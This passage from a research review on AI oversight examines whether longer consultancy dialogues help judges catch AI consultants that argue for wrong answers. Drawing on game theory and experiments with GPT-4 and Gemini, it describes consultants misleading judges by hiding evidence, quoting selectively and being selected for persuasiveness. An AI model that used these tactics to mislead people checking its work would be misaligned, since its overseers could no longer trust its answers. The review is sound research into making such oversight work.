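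More turns can help when the two sides' interests partly overlap. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, showed that long conversations can achieve more than a single message even when only one side has information to share. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, had the expert and the listener talk face to face before the expert wrote a report. In almost all cases, this allowed an outcome that both sides would prefer in advance to anything in Crawford and Sobel's single-message model. The conversation helped even when the expert was so biased that a single message would have conveyed nothing. The listener can contribute without knowing any facts, because two people who speak at the same time can produce a random result that neither controls. When the expert is unsure what will follow, revealing more information can become worthwhile.

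These results are encouraging for open consultancy, where a model may mostly favor correct answers but also favor pleasing ones. They don't address a consultant whose only goal is to get one of two answers accepted. However, *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver* (Whitmeyer, 2023) proves that when a speaker's aims don't depend on the truth, as with this consultant, a fully rational listener is better off if the speaker knows more.

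### When the speaker chooses the evidence

Speakers can do better if they control what evidence is produced. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate but must report the full result honestly. The court knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and it convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The court understands exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and knows that only half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, but that is just enough for it to convict them all. It makes the right decision in 70 cases, the same number as if it had acquitted everyone without any evidence. A model that writes a program and also chooses which tests to show the judge could do something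 similar with genuine results.

A rational court's average belief in guilt across all cases has to stay at 30%, so evidence that raises it in some cases must lower it in others. The naive judge in the story example breaks this rule, because every turn raises the judge's confidence in whichever answer the consultant is defending.

A rational judge who correctly understands how the consultant behaves also can't lose accuracy on average from one more reply, since the judge could ignore it. Extra turns can therefore do harm only if the judge gets tired or misunderstands how the consultant selects what to say, or if the consultant behaves differently in a longer dialogue. The consultant's behavior can change in this way. Forges and Koessler, in work on persuasion over several stages, give an example in which an expert of any type gains by waiting to certify evidence. This doesn't necessarily hurt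 the listener, but a consultant who expects ten turns may hold back something it would have revealed if it had only one.

### When a refusal is evidence

The main reply to this view is that a judge can learn from what the consultant fails to produce. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding something and assume it is unfavourable, he does best by revealing everything relevant.

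The reasoning is easiest to see with a product graded from 1 to 5, where each grade is equally common. If no seller revealed the grade, buyers would assume an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would reveal theirs. Buyers would then assume an average of 2 for the silent sellers, so sellers with a 3 would reveal theirs too. Sellers with a 2 would then do the same to avoid being taken for a 1. In the end only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so buyers can infer the grade even when a seller doesn't reveal it.

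This gives the judge a reason to keep asking. In the story with twenty relevant passages, the consultant defending the wrong answer has nothing favourable left after six turns. A judge who asks for a seventh passage will get something weaker or an excuse, whereas a consultant defending the right answer could continue for eight more turns. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. Extra turns raise the limit, and a consultant with a poor case runs out of good evidence sooner.

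The argument holds only if the judge can verify the evidence. Software can confirm a quotation, but it often can't confirm that a proposed experiment would work or that an argument has no gap. When the judge can't verify a reply, the consultant can make one up instead of refusing the question.

The judge must also notice that something is missing. In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". But a judge who hasn't read the Pashkov story can't ask for the Cubans' complaint about being framed, because the judge doesn't know it exists. If the judge asks more broadly for the best evidence against the consultant's answer, the consultant can offer something harmless. Where the rules limit quotations to a small part of the story, treating every quotation that stops early as suspicious would lower the judge's trust without helping the judge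 tell honest consultants from misleading ones, because honest consultants also have to leave most of the story out.

Finally, the judge must know that the consultant has the evidence. Milgrom mentions the case where a buyer can't tell how much information the salesman holds, but doesn't analyse it. Suppose a consultant with a wrong answer can never produce the passage the judge asks for. If a consultant with a right answer would fail only 10% of the time, a failure makes the odds that the answer is wrong ten times higher. If stories often omit such details and one with a right answer would fail 80% of the time, a failure makes those odds only 1.25 times higher. Non-experts rarely know which situation they are in. The inference is weaker still when the model is sincerely mistaken, since it may not know that contrary evidence exists.

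Milgrom's argument therefore works best when the judge asks specific questions about a source they know the consultant has read. The hard part is finding the right question, and a consultant has no reason to help the judge find it.

### Where the two views disagree

Both views can explain a change in overall accuracy, so a better test is to measure separately how often judges accept right and wrong answers. If extra turns expose errors, judges should accept fewer wrong answers. They might accept more right answers because they see more support, or slightly fewer because each check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If extra turns mainly help the consultant persuade, judges should accept more of both right and wrong answers.

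| As turns are added | If questioning exposes errors | If it mainly adds persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | Fewer | More |
| Right answers accepted | Slightly fewer, or more | More |
| Discrimination (d′) | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| Average confidence in the consultant's answer, when half are wrong | Stays near 50% if judges are well calibrated | Rises above 50% |

Extra turns could do harm even if accuracy stayed the same. If judges went from accepting 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones to accepting 80% and 60%, their accuracy would stay at 60%, but they would accept wrong answers a fifth more often. If they accepted fewer answers of both kinds, they might only have become more suspicious.

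The effect of more turns may also reverse as the dialogue gets longer. With the twenty passages, a naive judge gets more confident in the wrong answer until the sixth turn. After that, confidence should fall if the rules require the consultant to keep quoting relevant passages, but it may stay high if the consultant can fill the remaining turns without quoting them. Experiments could therefore find harm at three turns and a benefit at fifteen.

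Comparing a dialogue with a single statement that has the same number of words and quotations would isolate the effect of the judge's questions. Judges should accept fewer wrong answers after the dialogue if their questions expose what the consultant is hiding, and more if the questions mostly show the consultant which doubts to address.

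## Judge accuracy when the number of turns is set in advance

If the researcher fixes the number of turns beforehand, judges can't prolong the hard cases, so the test of whether extra turns help is fairer. In the most direct test, Khan and colleagues compared dialogues of one to six turns. Model judges became more accurate with more turns of consultancy, but not with more turns of debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared three turns with one and found no significant difference in accuracy for either consultancy or debate. Both papers tested models from 2023 and early 2024, which are far weaker than current ones.

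### One to six turns with model judges

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts, and used science fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. They kept only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly but fewer than half of readers answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story. The judge chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that readers had named the best decoy.

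The consultant was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each reply. Software labelled quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and a model without access to the story then picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. With the researchers' first instructions, the model judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones, so they rewrote the instructions until it discounted the unverified ones.

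A consultancy begins with an opening argument, and the judge asks the first question after that. One turn therefore contains no questions, three turns contain two, and six contain five. Comparing one turn with three tests whether questioning helps at all.

Across 400 questions, judge accuracy in consultancy rose with the number of turns. Consultants became less persuasive whether they were defending the right answer or the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suspect that the judge became less sycophantic towards the consultant as it asked more questions. That would be closer to losing trust in the consultant than to getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

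If judges accept fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, their accuracy rises only if acceptance of wrong answers falls more. This can happen because questioning exposes errors, or because a judge who starts out believing nearly everything becomes less trusting. The invented numbers below show two ways to get the pattern that Khan and colleagues found.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
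|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few turns | 95% | 90% | 52.5% | 0.4 |
| Many turns, judge only less trusting | 81% | 70% | 55.5% | 0.4 |
| Many turns, judge also better at spotting errors | 90% | 70% | 60% | 0.8 |

If judges' discrimination, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, stayed at the level in the first row, no change in trust could raise accuracy above about 57%. Any further improvement would have to come from better discrimination. The direction of the trends alone therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from discrimination.

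The judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones to begin with. In the paper's main comparison, which used three turns, model judges reached 54% accuracy with a consultant. Accuracy here is the average of the rates at which they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so they accepted right answers 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Their mistakes were also consistent. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by 4 points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. The judge was also overconfident, especially in consultancy, so a rule that ended the dialogue once the judge felt sure would often end it too early.

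The amount of material probably also grew with the number of turns. Each reply had a target of 200 words and a maximum of 300, and Khan and colleagues mention no adjustment for longer dialogues. If they made none, a six-turn consultancy contained about 1,200 words of argument and a one-turn consultancy about 200. Experts also had instructions to bring in new quotations rather than repeat old ones, so judges in the longer condition probably saw more of the story.

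The other was the number of chances the consultant had to concede. Models trained to be honest often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues worked hard on instructions to prevent this. Small changes in wording could still affect another 2–3% of questions. Every extra turn gives such a model another chance to concede, which would raise accuracy but wouldn't help against a deceptive model that doesn't concede.

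Extra turns did not bring the same improvement in debate. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate throughout, while weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two turns. Model judges did best after one or two turns. Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive to model judges as the debate continues. However, GPT-4-Turbo rated individual arguments for the wrong answer as less convincing in later turns. These can both be true if the weaker judges had trouble following a longer transcript, which is how Khan and colleagues explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline.

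### Three turns with human judges

Khan and colleagues also tested people, but only with three turns. They recruited 30 fluent English speakers, trained them for a week, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. These judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions.

Consultancy and debate each had a "static" and an "interactive" version, but the difference between the versions wasn't the same for both.

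| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Static | GPT-4-Turbo asks the questions, and a person reads the finished transcript | Nobody asks questions, and a person reads the finished transcript |
| Interactive | The person asks the questions | The person can comment or ask questions after each turn |

The two versions of consultancy differed in who asked the questions. Both had three turns and room for the same number of questions, and Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Their statement that more interaction by non-experts doesn't improve accuracy is based on the debates, where people were equally accurate with and without the chance to intervene. The debate results don't show whether a consultancy with more questions is better than one with fewer.

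People were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time, respectively. After a consultancy, people accepted right answers 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 8 points for model judges. If long consultancies helped the models mainly by making them less likely to accept wrong answers, people may have less to gain from long consultancies.

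Nearly all the difficulty came from dishonest consultants. The researchers read every transcript that ended in a wrong decision, along with the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. A single mistake could have several causes.

| Cause of the wrong decision | Share of wrong decisions in consultancy | Share of wrong decisions in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge failed to extract key evidence from the dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
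| Judge trusted the dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed evidence in it | 11% | 25% |
| Honest expert chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent's arguments | – | 26% |

Judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies, and at least 74% of those mistakes involved a dishonest consultant. About half the consultants were dishonest, so judges accepted at least roughly a third of the wrong answers consultants argued for and rejected at most about 11% of the right ones. Individual judges also varied far more in how well they handled dishonest consultants than honest ones.

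The main failure was therefore the same as in the Pashkov case. Consultants quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Only 14% of the mistakes in consultancy came from accepting a claim with no plausible support. Judges often asked for contrary evidence and didn't get it, but they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. A fourth or fifth turn would have given them more chances to ask, but most of them were already asking for the right kind of evidence.

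Debaters' mistakes may explain why extra turns didn't help in debate. The honest debater often failed to use a decisive quotation that was available. Debaters also repeated quotations from earlier turns, so a longer debate didn't necessarily reveal much more of the story.

Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire partway through the project, 44% said more than three turns would be useful, none said they usually decided after the first turn, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The amount of text seems to have had little effect on how accurately people judged debates. In an earlier trial, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80–110 words with arguments of 300–350 words, and human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in all of their trials of static debate with GPT-4 models.

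### Consultants selected to persuade

Extra turns might do more harm when the consultant is more persuasive. Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive by having them write more versions of each reply and choosing the most convincing, or by having another model criticise a draft so that the consultant could improve it. Neither method used the right answers.

Judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending correct ones. In debate, the same kind of selection for persuasiveness raised accuracy, because debaters improved more when they had the right answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell in consultancy because developers had already trained these models to argue well for correct answers, which left more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones, including through deception.

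The consultants in the test of one to six turns used this selection, with 16 versions of every reply, and still did worse as the dialogue grew longer. This counts against the view that more turns mainly help a misleading model. But the selection was based only on which version would be most persuasive at that point. It didn't reward a consultant for holding back a quotation, or for steering the judge towards a safe topic three questions later. These models weren't trained to win whole conversations, which might have taught them to do both.

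### Three turns or one on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether results from QuALITY would hold on other kinds of question, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, including QuALITY, the expert had a text that the judge couldn't see. Five others had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth used college-level questions with images.

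The consultant was Gemini 1.5 Pro, limited to 150 words per turn. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though only the last could read images. The standard dialogue had three turns. When Kenton and colleagues cut it to one, which removed both of the judge's questions, accuracy didn't change significantly in consultancy or debate. They call this consistent with the earlier results on QuALITY, but it matches only those for debate. In consultancy, Khan and colleagues had found an improvement.

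One of their sample transcripts shows questioning working well. The consultant had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996 rather than 2016. The judge asked for the name of the program, the name of the player and a source. The consultant named a program but no player, and said that the details might be hard to find. The judge pointed out the evasion and asked again, got another vague reply, and rejected the answer. The judge treated the missing details as evidence, as in Milgrom's argument. But the judge was also Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it may well have known the answer already, and a consultant that invented a player and a source would have been harder to catch.

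Across the experiment, consultancy often helped the judge little. On questions with images, the judge was significantly less accurate after three turns with a consultant than when it answered alone. In the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the text.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at open consultancy, where the consultant argues for its own answer. For this they used the existing dialogues in which the assigned answer was the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. Gemini's answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant's answer was right or wrong.

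Judges who accept right and wrong answers at the same rate have a d′ of zero. Their accuracy may still look good because the consultant is usually right, but the dialogue isn't helping them spot its wrong answers. Developers who trained a model on these verdicts would reward its wrong answers at the same rate as its right ones. In open debate, judges rejected the model's wrong choices far more often, though they also rejected more of its right ones.

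Judges were also worse at rejecting wrong answers the consultant had chosen than ones the researchers had assigned. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a strong model makes its own mistakes on harder questions, where a weaker judge is also likely to struggle. The simulations by Sedoc and colleagues showed a similar difference between sincere and assigned errors. However, the selected dialogues aren't quite examples of sincere advice, because the instructions told every consultant that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty".

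### Why the two papers might disagree

The results may differ because Khan and colleagues tested up to six turns, while Kenton and colleagues stopped at three. If the benefit of a longer dialogue builds up slowly, or appears only after the consultant has used up its best evidence, Kenton and colleagues would have missed most of it.

It could also miss a moderate benefit within three turns. On a single task with 128 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Combining the three tasks with hidden texts reduces the margin to about 5 points. The lack of a significant effect therefore doesn't rule out a gain of a few points or a small loss.

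The consultants also differed between the studies. Khan and colleagues allowed them up to 300 words per reply, twice the limit that Kenton and colleagues set, and used a model to pick the most persuasive replies. Kenton and colleagues used this kind of selection for debaters but describe none for consultants. Judges who saw the more persuasive replies may have started out more trusting, in which case a few sceptical questions could raise accuracy without improving discrimination.

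The quality of the questions may also matter. When Khan and colleagues compared different judges, GPT-4-Turbo asked all the questions, and the weaker models only read the transcripts and decided. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the weak judges had to think of their own questions. A model as small as Gemma 7B may have gained little from two extra turns because it didn't know what to ask.

The type of task probably explains less, because the number of turns had no significant effect even on the tasks with hidden texts. Longer dialogues might be expected to help less on the other six of the nine tasks, which had no hidden text to reveal. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong on a logic task, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own faulty reasoning. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw already, so the judge didn't need more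 information.

### Later experiments

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also varied the number of turns, using 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The experts were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and the judge was the weaker GPT-4o-mini. They subtracted the score an expert earns from the judge when arguing for the wrong answer from the score it earns when arguing for the right one. A difference of zero means that honesty brings no advantage, and the maximum is 2.

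| Set-up | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, judge speaks first | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Consultancy, consultant speaks first | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Debate, both sides argue at once | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| Debate, one side after the other | 1.39 | 1.37 |

The advantage of honesty shrank slightly in both kinds of consultancy, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report no significant effect from the number of turns. Removing the questions made a much larger difference. The judge scored 1.23 after reading a single one-sided argument, about the same as with no argument at all. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that interacting with the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate.

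That conclusion needs some caution, because some of the gap could come from differences in the wording of the experts' instructions. Consultants were told that their only goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Experts who gave a single argument were also told to make a strong case regardless of the truth, but their instructions were written for a debate, and they were told to expect an opponent. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that going from two turns to four helps a weak judge.

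Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on programming and logic problems, with a consultant defending its own answer. In their main experiments the judge asked no questions, so each extra turn only added more argument from the consultant. They found that consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the consultant whether or not it was right, as the persuasion view predicts. In preliminary runs with a Qwen model, letting the judge ask questions did not significantly change accuracy.

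No published experiment appears to have varied the number of consultancy turns with human judges. The recent studies with people all use three turns, so we can use them to compare judgments before and after a dialogue, but not short dialogues with long ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with GPT-4o as the consultant. Over 448 consultancies, accuracy went from 61.4% before the dialogue to 60.0% after it. The paper breaks the results down by the consultant's position, so we can calculate how often judges agreed with the consultant.

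| | Before the dialogue | After three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with a consultant who is right | 62% (135 of 218) | 84% (183 of 218) |
| Judge agrees with a consultant who is wrong | 39% (90 of 230) | 63% (144 of 230) |
| d′ | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Agreement rose by 22 points when the consultant was right and by 23 points when it was wrong, so the conversation persuaded people but hardly improved their ability to tell whether the consultant was right. There was no one-turn condition, so the opening argument may have caused most of the increase, and the judge's questions may even have reduced it.

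*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar result with a stronger consultant, Claude Opus 4.5, and claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Accuracy was 51% before three turns of consultancy and 49% afterwards, a difference that could be chance. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues also had three turns, but their accuracy was 78%. They had spent a week in training and could rely on software to confirm that each quotation came from the story.

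## Whether a judge's own questions draw out hidden evidence

Judges who can ask as many questions as they like don't always find the passage a dishonest consultant is hiding, though they might find it more often than judges limited to three turns. Michael and colleagues let judges question a consultant for as long as they liked, and the judges still chose the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. In roughly half of those cases, they never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

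### Questioning without a fixed limit

The 19 participants in Michael and colleagues' study served as both judges and experts. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student. A consultant could write up to 1,500 characters a turn, including up to 500 characters of certified quotations. After each reply, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another turn. The consultant could see these probabilities.

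The researchers ranked judges by their average score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue)

A judge scores 0 for being certain of the right answer at once, −1 for stopping at once with both answers at 50%, and −3.3 or worse for giving the right answer only a 10% chance. A confident mistake therefore lowers the score much more than an extra question does.

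| | Sessions | Average turns | New quotation per turn (characters) | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultant | 96 | 4.0 | 402 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 4.2 | 169 | 80% | −1.16 |
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 362 | 84% | −0.89 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 3.8 | 127 | 78% | −1.20 |

Judges who questioned a human consultant scored worse on average than the −1 they would have got by asking nothing and leaving both answers at 50%. Most of the shortfall came from the penalty for extra turns, which took off up to 0.2 points over four turns. Without the penalty, their average would still have been close to −1. Michael and colleagues estimate that these judges gained about 0.01 bits a turn, compared with 0.09 in human debates. One bit would take a judge from 50% to certainty in the right answer.

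Judges could be right 74% of the time and still gain almost nothing because they were overconfident. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always claims to be 74% sure scores −0.83 on average, before any penalty for turns. If the same judge always claims to be 90% sure, the average is −0.98, about the same as for a judge who never asked a question. In consultancy, the judges' final confidence differed from their accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 11 in human debate.

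Judges in consultancy also did worse than judges in debate, even though they saw more of the story, all of it chosen by one side. By the end, human consultants had quoted about 5.8% of the text, and human debaters had quoted 3.5%.

The comparison with debate is less secure than it looks in the table. The ten-point difference in accuracy between human consultancy and human debate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), though it remains significant after accounting for differences between judges. The researchers also didn't assign sessions to the two methods at random. They started collecting debates in February 2023 and developed the consultancy format only in June, by which time some participants had changed.

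### Honest and dishonest consultants

Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 was dishonest, judges caught it in 87% of cases, but they also rejected about a quarter of the right answers it defended. The published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of discrimination (d′). The 88% below assumes that human consultants were honest in half their sessions.

| Consultant | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
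|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 40% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.8 |

Judges trusted GPT-4 less overall than human consultants and may also have been better at telling when it was wrong, though with so few sessions the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance. Judges reported that asking GPT-4 about the other answer or for a summary of the whole story often exposed its lies. But they found it hard to get new evidence from it, and about 26% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% for human consultants. Extra turns with GPT-4 therefore gave the judge more chances to catch a clumsy lie but revealed little more of the story.

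These results are better evidence about GPT-4 in 2023 than about models in general. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it bad at lying, and that better prompting might have helped it lie more convincingly. The human consultants, many of them competitive debaters, are probably a better guide to how a capable model would behave if it were trying to win.

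The researchers also reviewed the sessions with human experts that ended in a wrong decision. About 25 of these were consultancies. One mistake could have several causes.

| What went wrong | Consultancy mistakes | Debate mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Wrong answer fitted the judge's intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 20% | 38% |
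| Honest expert left out important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge stopped after one turn | 8% | 25% |
| Judge stopped right after changing their mind | 4% | 8% |

The first row matches the main failure that Khan and colleagues found when they limited judges to three turns. The failure still occurred when judges were free to continue.

### A session in which questioning worked

Michael and colleagues reproduce one long consultancy in which the judge did uncover the hidden evidence. The story, "Muck Man", is about changelings, people whose bodies doctors have altered for life on other planets. The judge's task was to identify the primary benefit of becoming a changeling. The right answer is efficient labour and reduced prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers.

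| Replies so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's confidence in the wrong answer | 45% | 60% | 50% | 70% | 55% | 75% | 65% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

In the first reply, the consultant quoted a fragment about the greater "advantages of changeling bodies". The judge asked what the surrounding text was about. The consultant answered other questions first, with vivid examples of changelings that could glide between trees or jump like grasshoppers. The judge leaned further towards the wrong answer and was 75% sure of it after five replies.

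The judge kept returning to the same fragment. In the sixth reply, the consultant finally quoted a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by working as changelings. The judge then asked for everything between the fragment and the law. The consultant quoted the words on either side of one clause but left out the clause itself. Each certified quotation shows its position in the story, so the judge could see the gap and demanded the missing words, which were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge's confidence in the right answer rose to 90%.

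These requests were checks in the sense used earlier. They were useful because they named an exact stretch of text, so the consultant couldn't satisfy them with a harmless passage from elsewhere, and because the software showed whether the consultant had complied.

The judge in the long Pashkov session had a similar chance when the consultant cut short the quotation about the arrested Cubans and offered to supply the rest next time. Instead of asking for the rest, the judge asked for a fuller summary of events. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer stayed between 46% and 70% over eleven replies.

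In feedback sessions, participants gave similar advice. They said judges should ask the consultant to extend particular quotations, giving line numbers, and should present their own version of the opposing story. The consultant will then look harder for evidence against that version and may expose a lie. A general request for opposing evidence might not work, because a dishonest consultant can reply that the text contains none.

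The judge in the "Muck Man" session needed extra turns because the consultant revealed the passage a few words at a time. If consultants had been required to quote the sentences around any passage they relied on, the judge might have seen the decisive clause in the first or second reply. Michael and colleagues call the successful outcome atypical of consultancy and expect such questioning to get harder when the body of evidence is larger or the expert is better at hiding it.

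### Open-ended chat with an unreliable assistant

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer difficult questions with help from a chat assistant made by Anthropic. The assistant made many mistakes, but nobody had instructed it to mislead. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects. The other came from QuALITY, and participants had only five minutes to consult a story of about 5,000 words.

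| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People working with the model did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. Their dialogues averaged 10.9 turns on the exam questions and 6.3 on the story questions, though the paper may count each message as a turn.

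The participants' notes suggest why their questions worked. On the story questions, they asked the model for a quotation containing the answer, then looked it up in the text. Even when the model paraphrased, it usually mentioned a distinctive term they could search for. The judges questioning human consultants about Pashkov and the changelings could not search the text, so they depended on the consultant to reveal it.

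On the exam questions, participants had nothing to look up, but they could reset the conversation to clear the model's memory of it. Some asked about each possible answer separately, as a true-or-false question, and reset the conversation in between. If the model supported two incompatible answers, they knew it was unreliable on that question. A consultant that remembers the whole dialogue can keep its answers consistent, so the method works partly because it breaks one long conversation into several short ones.

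The experiment was small, with four people per task answering 100 questions each under each condition. Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant in each group because those two did better alone than the model and so weren't really non-experts. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which a supervisor wouldn't in practice. They still accepted some plausible-sounding false claims. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on 88% of the story questions and 81% of the exam questions.

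### Why long dialogues look worse

Long dialogues of this kind tend to be about the hard questions, so comparing judges' accuracy by dialogue length can be misleading. Suppose a judge faces 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On the easy ones, the judge feels sure after two turns and is right 95% of the time. On the hard ones, the judge would be right 55% of the time after two turns but continues to six, which raises accuracy to 65%. Accuracy would then be 30 points lower in the long dialogues than in the short ones, even though the extra turns raised it by ten points on the hard questions.

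The bias can also favor long dialogues. If a smooth consultant quickly persuades the judge of a wrong answer, the dialogue ends early and the mistake counts against short dialogues, while the long dialogues are those in which the judge resisted.

*Confirmation bias* reanalyzes the data from Bowman and colleagues and finds that, on the exam questions, people were significantly less likely to be right when they took more than one turn with the model. A replication showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that people answered without asking much when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, and it doesn't conclude that longer conversations caused the errors. This would also explain how people and the model together could beat either one alone even if nobody was good at spotting the model's errors.

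In human debates, 25% of judges' mistakes came after a single turn. In one debate, the judge stopped after the opening statements, remarking that there was unlikely to be any follow-up, and chose the wrong answer even though the honest side had already quoted the narrator's tears as evidence that he felt emotion. But the error table counts only wrong decisions, so we can't tell from it how many judges stopped after one turn and were right, or how risky stopping early was.

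Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more turn after the opening round and after any change in the judge's preferred answer. In debate, this would let the other side reply to whatever had persuaded the judge. It would probably help less in consultancy, because the next message comes from the same consultant and at most 12% of mistakes involved a judge stopping at either of those points.

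Recording judges' probabilities after each turn helps with the problem, because it allows the same judge to be followed through a session. But only sessions still unsettled after turn five have a turn six. To measure the effect of extra questioning, a researcher would need to decide at random which judges must continue.

### When the model is right most of the time

*Confirmation bias* also reports two new experiments with people who knew that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first, 192 people questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Half of the people also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. The instructions taught everyone the questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues.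 People spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

With questioning, the judges' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. Even though the model had no instructions to mislead them, some of the information it had was lost in the conversation.

The published figures include 192 cases, one per person, in which the model was wrong. People gave the right answer in 72 of them (38%), and the researchers read those conversations. In 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the chat, so nobody had to catch an error. In 40, people had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information. Skilful questioning therefore seems to have overcome the model's error in about a fifth of the 192 cases. The overall accuracy implies that people accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and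 62% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6.

Many of the successes depended on the model contradicting itself. *Confirmation bias* notes that this method would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

Perhaps people fail because they don't know what to ask. The second experiment tested this by suggesting what to look into. In it, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, which were again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They couldn't question GPT-4, but half received a list of points to investigate, also written by GPT-4. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, subject experts thought at least one point on the list would probably lead a non-expert in the right direction.

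The lists made no significant difference: people with a list were right 73% of the time, and people without one 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Often fewer than half of the points on a list were useful, so people still had to recognise the good ones and interpret what they found.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) also reports signs that people searching for information with a chatbot relied on it too much. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to find the right one.

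### A conversation compared with a one-line hint

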